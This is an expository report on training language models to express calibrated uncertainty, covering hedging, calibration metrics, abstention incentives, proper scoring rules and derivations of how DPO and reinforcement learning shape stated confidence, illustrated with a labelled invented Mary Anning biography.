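# Training language models with preference methods to express uncertainty in their answers

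## Stated uncertainty, calibration and preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. They can then answer factual questions, but some of their answers are wrong. The wording rarely shows which ones, because a model tends to state an invented date as firmly as a correct one. Researchers have tried to change this after pre-training by teaching models to mark the claims they may have wrong. Many of these attempts use preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better.

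Suppose a user asks for a short life of the fossil collector Mary Anning, and a model writes this (an invented example):

Mary Anning was an English fossil collector, born in Lyme Regis in 1799. Her father was a fisherman. In 1823 she found the first complete skeleton of a plesiosaur. She died in Lyme Regis in 1852.

Two of these claims are false. Anning's father was a cabinetmaker, and she died in 1847. A reader who does not already know this cannot pick out the errors, since everything comes in the same flat tone. Compare a version with hedges on the doubtful claims:

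> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector, born in Lyme Regis in 1799. Her father may have been a fisherman. In 1823 she found the first complete skeleton of a plesiosaur. She died in Lyme Regis, possibly in 1852, though I am not sure of the year.

The hedged version has the same wrong trade and wrong year, so it is no more accurate, but its reader can see which two things to look up. Training for accuracy and training for hedging both address false claims, but they have different goals. FactAlign, which trains for factual accuracy and teaches no hedging, is meant to produce a model that writes the correct year, "1847". LoGU trains hedging claim by claim, so the intended result is a model that writes "possibly in 1852".

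### Hedges, verbalized confidence and abstention

A *hedge*, which some papers call an "epistemic marker", is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may have been" or "I am not sure". *Verbalized confidence* is an explicit confidence level that the model writes into its answer, as a number ("60%") or in words ("medium confidence"). *Abstention* means declining to answer a question or to make a claim. A model that left out Anning's year of death but answered the rest would be abstaining on that one claim.

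A model that abstains when its confidence is low can withhold a lot of correct information. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated this with a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The simulation assumed confidence scores near the weak end of what published studies report; with scores at the strong end, the model still withheld about 28%. A model that hedges can give those answers and warn that they may be wrong.

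But the warning has to have a stable meaning, and recent models do poorly at this. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated each of 13 models' average confidence in sentences where it used a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within the same dataset and by 0.26 across datasets. So when a model says "probably" about different subjects, its own confidence may be rather different.

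*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that stated confidence can fail for two reasons. The model may lack a usable internal signal of its uncertainty, or it may have one but express it poorly. Either failure can produce a bad score for verbalized confidence, so the score alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

To check an answer like the Anning biography, researchers cut it into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The biography contains nine:

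- Anning was English.
- She was a fossil collector.
- She was born in Lyme Regis.
- She was born in 1799.
- Her father was a fisherman.
- She found the first complete plesiosaur skeleton.
- She found it in 1823.
- She died in Lyme Regis.
- She died in 1852.

The biography's last sentence makes a true claim about the place and a false one about the year, so a single rating for the whole sentence would not distinguish them.

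### Calibration and how to compute it

If a model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this example to explain calibration, and they measure departures from it by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then one averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

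$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| the number of answers in bin *m*; acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Take a model that answers ten questions and uses three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
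|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.29. The model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.6 and underconfident at 0.2.

The result depends on the bins. If the five less confident answers share one bin, that bin has an average confidence of 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.40. Overconfidence at 0.6 and underconfidence at 0.2 now nearly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.17 although no answer has changed. Binning also affected the results of a real evaluation in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a median ECE of 0.073 with fifteen bins of equal width and 0.123 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The model mostly stated its confidence as one of a few round numbers,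 which makes the choice of bins matter more.

A more serious problem is that ECE can be zero even when a model's stated confidence tells the reader nothing about which answers to trust. Five of the ten toy answers are correct, so a model that wrote "50%" after every one would have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a case to separate calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

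Many papers therefore also report the *Brier score*: the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better. Writing "50%" every time earns 0.25, and perfect foresight would earn 0. The model in the table earns 0.32, so it would have done better to write "50%" throughout. (The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.)

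### Factual and faithful calibration

ECE as computed above measures *factual calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims are true. *Faithful calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the model's own confidence, whether or not the claims are true.

The model's own confidence is not directly visible, so researchers usually estimate it by asking again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled twenty further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. If a model writes that Anning died in 1852, and twelve of the twenty new answers give some other year, its confidence in 1852 is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. A second language model, acting as judge, then reads the original answer and scores its decisiveness: how likely the claim seems from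 the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response *R* is one minus the average gap over its claims *A*:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

If "She died in 1852" has a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.4. If the judge gives "possibly in 1852" a decisiveness of 0.4, the hedged claim is perfectly faithful.

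Now suppose instead that a mistaken web page about Anning circulated widely, the model trained on many copies of it, and all twenty new answers give 1852. The flat sentence "She died in 1852" is then perfectly faithful, since the model is as sure as it sounds. Factually it is as badly calibrated as a claim can be. Teaching the model to hedge here, on the ground that its claims of this sort often turn out false, would improve factual calibration and damage faithful calibration, because the model would sound less sure than it is. (The thought experiment in the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues has a model that learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels.)

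Researchers disagree about whether to aim for faithfulness. Supporters argue that it is feasible because a model can report its own uncertainty without being able to tell truth from error. Critics argue that a reader looking up a date of death wants the date, and that even perfect faithfulness does nothing about errors the model makes consistently. Yona and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will remove them.

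Measurements also show that faithful wording does not reliably accompany good factual calibration. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and measured, for each model, the correlation between the faithfulness of its wording and the ECE of its sampled confidence. The correlation was between −0.25 and 0.25 in nine models. It was positive in six of the other seven, meaning that more faithful wording went with worse factual calibration, although four of those six belong to one model family, Tulu 3. The same experiments give a reason to train models to express uncertainty. Without an instruction to do so, models often wrote no hedges, even when their sampled answers disagreed widely.

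### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and RLHF

The simplest way to change a model's style is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To teach hedging with SFT, developers collect answers that hedge in the right places and train the model on them.

Preference training starts from comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. From many such picks, developers train a *reward model*, which gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

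$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that annotators should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that this training maximises as

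$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, gives to prompts from a dataset 𝒟. The second penalizes the model for diverging from the *reference model* π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without it, the model in training may find odd answers that score well for no good reason, or produce only a handful of high-scoring ones.

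The penalty has a consequence for hedging, which one can read off the exact solution of this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

If the reference model has only two possible answers, a hedged one with a probability of 1% and a flat one with 99%, the hedged answer needs a reward advantage of β ln 99, or about 4.6β, for the trained model to write both equally often. A model that almost never hedges at the start therefore needs a large reward advantage for hedging, and a round of SFT on hedged examples beforehand would reduce it.

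### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their step is to turn the exact solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model: β log(π*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that one can minimise directly on a dataset of comparisons:

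$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad\text{where}\quad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- 𝒟 is now the dataset of comparisons, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- *x* is a prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred ("winning") answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the losing one.
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen reference model.
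- The fraction is the factor by which training has made an answer *y* more or less likely, and *s*(*y*) is the logarithm of that factor.
- β is the same price as before: the larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the model favours the winner.

Suppose the hedged Anning biography is the winner, the flat one is the loser, and β = 0.1. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the hedged answer 7.4 times as likely as before (a logarithm of 2) and the flat one 0.37 times as likely (a logarithm of −1). The quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.55. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the updates are largest for pairs that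 the model still ranks the wrong way round.

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss has no term for whether an answer is true, so its effect on a model's stated uncertainty depends on how the preferred answers were chosen. For example, swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a dataset that favors hedged answers would train the model to stop hedging.

### PPO and GRPO

Researchers who use an explicit reward need an algorithm to maximise it. For years the standard choice in RLHF was PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes the model's answers more likely when they score better than expected and less likely when they score worse. An additional learned network, the value function, predicts the expected score. PPO also clips its updates to discourage large changes. Once the probability of a piece of text has moved a set distance in the favoured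 direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which does not use a value function as PPO does. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both algorithms can penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss.

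For verbalized confidence, a short formula can compute the reward from the stated number and whether the answer is correct, so no reward model is needed.

### Why long answers are harder

An answer to "When did Mary Anning die?" makes one claim, so a single confidence level is enough. The biography makes nine claims, seven of which are true. If a model ended it with "I am 78% confident in this answer", that figure would roughly match the share of true claims, but the reader would not know that the false ones are the father's trade and the year of death.

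Treating the number as the probability that the *whole* text is correct does not help, because nearly every long answer would then get a low number, including answers in which almost everything is right. If nine claims each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all nine are true is 63%. With fifty such claims, it is under 8%.

Training is also harder for long answers. Somebody has to split the text into claims, check each one, and find wording that hedges the doubtful ones without spoiling the rest. A single reward for the whole text does not show which hedges affected it, and an annotator may prefer a biography for its style. Even supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works better on short answers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2025), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used SFT to match models' wording to their own confidence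 and got well-calibrated hedges, particularly where an answer contained a single claim.

### Teaching GPT-3 by imitation

Training models to state their confidence predates most of this work on hedging. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) reported what they believed was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly additions and subtractions. They labeled each answer with a confidence equal to the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the label when given the question and the answer. The answers stayed fixed, so training could improve only the stated confidence.

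Some of the model's skill at stating its confidence carried over to kinds of question left out of its training. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number smaller than 100"), its stated confidence had a Brier score of 22.0 as a percentage (lower is better). Always guessing the same confidence scored 34.1, and the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own answers scored 37.4. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 15.5, no better than the constant guess at 15.3 and clearly worse than GPT-3's own probabilities at 10.4. Another comparison in the paper gives 29.0 and 12.7 for stated confidence on the same two tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

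In a version with five verbal confidence levels, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "lowest" and "highest". GPT-3 could evidently learn the labels as a code, without relying on what the words ordinarily mean.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were the weak point. A label describes a type of question, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get low confidence merely because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. They chose supervised learning partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier, but called it "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. With such a reward, no one would have to guess the right label beforehand, because GPT-3 would state a confidence in its own answer to 10 × 10 and get a lower reward for giving a correct answer low confidence.

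Preference training could also help with a problem that Yona and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. Where a model should hedge depends on its current knowledge, but an SFT dataset is fixed. If an example teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about a fact within its knowledge, it trains the model to express uncertainty it doesn't have. Reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model, so the training target can change with the model's knowledge. DPO helps less with this problem because its pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, which can also become outdated. Unlike imitation, though, DPO trains the model to avoid the losing answer, which can be a false claim stated without a hedge or a true one with too many hedges.

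## Theory: which rewards make honest uncertainty pay

### The abstention threshold

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer to "When did Mary Anning die?" has a probability *p* of being correct, the model scores *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should answer even when *p* is tiny.

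A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by paying *t* points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Either way, the best policy is to answer when *p* exceeds *t* and otherwise abstain.

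Under right-or-wrong grading, a hedge never raises the score. A grader may treat "possibly in 1852" just like "in 1852", in which case the hedge has no effect. A stricter grader may treat it as an abstention, which gets no credit even if 1852 is correct.

### Why guessing survives training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of false claims based on this incentive. It defines a "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood and first explains why pre-training produces hallucinations even from error-free text.

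Their proof compares writing with classifying. Imagine a classifier that has to say whether a text is valid, where half of the test texts come from the error-free training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job: one calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|ℰ|, where |ℰ| is the number of possible errors. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the misclassification rate ("iiv" is for "is it valid") and |𝒱| is the number of valid texts, the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

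$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the training distribution and the model give to texts above that cut-off. Standard pre-training keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. For birthdays, |𝒱|/|ℰ| is also small, since each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. The bound therefore depends mainly on err<sub>iiv</sub>, which is large wherever the data contain no pattern that separates true from false. In one simplified setting, the bound is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

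Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration and conclude that a model with no such errors must be miscalibrated. This conclusion is about the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts, so it doesn't rule out a model that writes "I don't know" or states an accurate confidence in its answer.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, defines truth only by what the document distribution contains. Under that definition, a model that repeats a popular error from its training documents is not hallucinating. The 2025 bound avoids this problem by assuming error-free documents, and errors in real documents can only add to the model's errors.

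The account also covers later training, which ought to remove confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models. On most of these benchmarks, a method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions gains nothing, and it loses points whenever it also withholds a correct answer.

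*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, tests this last step. Four models answered the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1. The researchers then put the scoring rule into the prompt, which they call an "open rubric", and let the model choose the better of its two answers when the rule forbade abstaining. With these changes, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero.

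So a developer who selects by accuracy would reject a safeguard that makes the model more reliable. The experiment does not show that such selection caused today's models to guess, because it did not involve training a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Preference training could encourage guessing more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can inherit annotators' preference for confident answers.

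### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better rewards would change the style of a model's output but give it no basis for deciding when to abstain. They say that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, cannot withhold an answer because it has to produce some continuation of the text. They also say that its token probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in the training text and carry no information about whether the model knows the fact. Their remedy, a "Licensing Oracle", checks each claim against a structured database outside the model and forces an abstention if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

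Part of this objection does not apply to Kalai and colleagues, because they also trace the original errors to pre-training and not to grading. And "I don't know" is a continuation, which a model can learn to produce. The real disagreement is over whether anything inside the model is informative about its errors. A signal correlated with being right would be enough, even if it were not knowledge in any deep sense. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3's stated confidence did better than a constant guess on one of two new kinds of question, which is hard to explain if no such signal exists. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about errors that a model makes as readily as it states facts. No reward can teach a model to hedge selectively on those errors, but an outside check can help if the database covers the claim.

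Models may also fail to apply a threshold even when the prompt states one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 1,000 short questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

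Poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason. In a second test, Moon showed each model an answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. A sensible response that changed gradually with the threshold would score only about 0.22. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

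Training may work when prompting doesn't, although the evidence favours a fixed penalty over a variable one. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, but it did not follow new thresholds consistently. According to Moon's summary, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained with many penalties in its prompts responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside.

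### Proper scoring rules

A threshold yields a yes-or-no decision. To get a truthful number out of a model one needs a proper scoring rule. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the formal definition. Let *R*(*q*, *y*) be the score for stating a probability *q* when the outcome is *y*, with *y* = 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The rule is proper if

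$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[R(p,y)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[R(q,y)\bigr]\quad\text{for every } q$$

where *p* is the true probability. It is *strictly* proper if stating *p* is the only way to reach the maximum. Two strictly proper rules are in common use. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better. The other is the Brier score, which for a single claim is (*q* − *y*)².

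Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the model states 0.7, 0.95 or 0.5:

| Stated | Log score if true | Log score if false | Expected log score | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.93 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

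Under both the Brier and log rules, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and a non-committal 0.5 gives a lower expected loss than the overconfident 0.95. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the reported one, the expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so misreporting adds the squared distance between the two. The log score penalizes misreporting more heavily near 0 and 1, and the loss is infinite when a model states certainty and is wrong.

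Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the loss is the distance |*q* − *y*| and an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. Stating 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. A model trained on this loss would learn to claim certainty about every answer that is more likely than not to be correct.

Thresholds and scoring rules are closely related. As Moon notes, the threshold score is the building block from which one can assemble proper scoring rules. Take the version that pays 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error, and suppose a model that states *q* must answer whenever *q* > *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its payment is

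$$\int_0^q y\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt\;=\;\tfrac12\bigl[\,1+y-(q-y)^2\,\bigr]$$

This is one point for correctness minus the Brier loss, apart from a constant and a factor of one half. Stating a number therefore means committing at every threshold at once.

The extra point for a correct answer matters when the model chooses both its answer and its confidence. With the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With the extra point, an honest model's expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reward, used in a method called RLCR, with a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages guessing.

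Using the log score instead can make deliberate nonsense score higher than an honest answer. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense would receive zero. Puri and colleagues accordingly say that the proof behind RLCR covers only a particular class of proper scoring rules.

### What DPO learns from hedged and flat claims

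DPO uses pairs of answers instead of a numerical reward, so its effect on uncertainty is a little harder to work out. The derivation here is this report's own. It assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, that the two answers in a pair differ in only one claim, and that the model can represent *p*, the chance that the claim is true.

Let *a* be the flat answer "Her father was a fisherman" and *h* the hedged answer "Her father may have been a fisherman". A fact-checker labels the pair: the hedge wins if the claim is false and the assertion wins if it is true. LoGU, which trains hedging directly, builds its pairs on a similar principle. (FactAlign trains for factual accuracy, so its goal is to raise *p* itself, whereas here *p* is given and only the wording can change.)

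Among many claims with the same *p*, the hedge wins in a share 1 − *p* of the pairs. Write Δ = *s*(*h*) − *s*(*a*), where *s* is, as before, the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The average DPO loss on these pairs is

$$-(1-p)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\;-\;p\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is the log score, with its sign reversed, for forecasting that the hedge will win with probability σ(βΔ). Since the log score is strictly proper, the minimum is at σ(βΔ) = 1 − *p*. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

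$$\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(a)}\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO does produce an honest forecast, then, but it forecasts which answer wins, and it appears in the ratio between trained and reference probabilities, which the reader never sees. In the text itself, the exponent 1/β exaggerates every departure from even chances. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so at *p* = 0.6 the factor is (0.4/0.6)<sup>10</sup>, about 0.017.

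The next table gives the results for β = 0.1, for a reference model that hedges half the time and for one that hedges 1% of the time:

| Chance that the claim is true | Factor on the odds of hedging | Hedges, if the reference hedges 50% | Hedges, if the reference hedges 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4,784 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.45 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.1% |
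| 0.6 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |

The model learns to hedge only when a claim's chance of being true falls below a roughly fixed threshold. It states a claim with a 60% chance of being true as flatly as one with a 99% chance, although a reader would surely want a warning about the first. If the reference model rarely hedges, the threshold also drops, in this example from 0.5 to about 0.39, so the trained model hedges even fewer doubtful claims.

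A developer can move the threshold back up by counting each pair with a false claim *w* times in the training data. The factor becomes (*w*(1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>1/β</sup>, and for a reference model with even odds the threshold is *w*/(1 + *w*). Setting the threshold to *t* requires *w* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the same expression as the penalty for a wrong answer. With *w* = 3, the model would hedge most claims for which *p* is below 0.75.

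Raising β softens the threshold, but it also makes hedging more random and more dependent on the reference model. With β = 1 and an even-handed reference model, the trained model hedges with probability 1 − *p*, so a claim at 0.6 gets a hedge 40% of the time. This behaviour is graded only on average over many answers, because a single reader still gets either a hedge or a flat assertion. Also with β = 1, a reference model that hedges 1% of the time lowers the threshold to 0.01.

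Another option is to change the loss. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) keeps the pairs but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). It pulls the difference in *s* between winner and loser towards a fixed target, which is 1/(2β) in the form given in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). Repeating the calculation with that loss gives a factor of exp((1 − 2*p*)/(2β)). At β = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6 this is 0.37, so training from a reference model that hedges half the time would give a model that hedges 27% of the time instead of 1.7%. The turning point is still at *p* = 0.5.

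The formula's most doubtful assumption is exact optimisation. Every claim is either true or false, and *p* lies between 0 and 1 only because the model cannot tell some true claims from some false ones. If training repeats the same pairs until the model recognises each of them, the model can predict every winner with certainty, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows without limit. Stopping early has the opposite effect and leaves the model less extreme than the values in the table.

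The loss also determines only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) shows that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Training could therefore make both sentences about Anning's father less likely and some third sentence more likely, and the formula would still hold.

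Real pairs often consist of two whole biographies, so the quantity in the loss is a sum over all the claims, and a large change on one claim can make up for no change on another. The third assumption fails whenever the model lacks a usable signal for some kind of claim. The formula then applies with *p* equal to the fraction of those claims that are true. If 60% of a model's claims about fathers' trades are true and it has no usable signal to separate them from the false ones, it will learn to assert nearly all of them.

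### What DPO learns from numerical tags

Training on numerical confidence scores might avoid the threshold. Methods such as LoVeC have a model attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 10, the winning score in each pair comes from a fact check, and the losing score is picked at random from the other ten values. The derivation below is again this report's own, and it makes the same three assumptions and uses pairs that differ only in the score.

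Let *f*(*i*) be the chance that the fact check gives the value *i* for claims of this kind. The value *i* beats *j* with frequency *f*(*i*)/10 and loses to it with frequency *f*(*j*)/10, so it wins a share *f*(*i*)/(*f*(*i*) + *f*(*j*)) of their meetings. Setting σ(β(*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*))) equal to that share for every pair of values gives

$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,f(i)^{1/\beta}$$

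This result agrees with a more general theorem. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that preference optimisation, given enough data, fits the distribution that the preferences imply. Here that distribution is *f*, and the exponent 1/β sharpens it.

If a fact check returns 10 for true claims and 0 for false ones, the honest tag for claims with a 60% chance of being true is 6. But 6 never wins a comparison, so its probability at the optimum is zero. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives every tag equal probability, the trained model writes 10 about 98% of the time and 0 otherwise. A fact check with more possible results does not necessarily help. If it returns 10 for half of the claims, 5 for a fifth and 0 for the rest, the average is again 6, and the model writes 10 more than 99% of the time. Training pushes the tag away from the average towards the most likely result.

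Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward behaves quite differently. Let *q* be the tag divided by 10, and the reward −(*q* − *y*)². Apart from a constant, the expected reward is −(*q* − *p*)², and the exact solution of the RLHF objective becomes

$$\pi(q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\,\exp\bigl(-(q-p)^2/\beta\bigr)$$

If the reference model gives every tag equal probability, this distribution peaks at the honest value, and a smaller β concentrates the tags more tightly around that value. In DPO with these pairs, a smaller β instead pushes the tags to the extremes.

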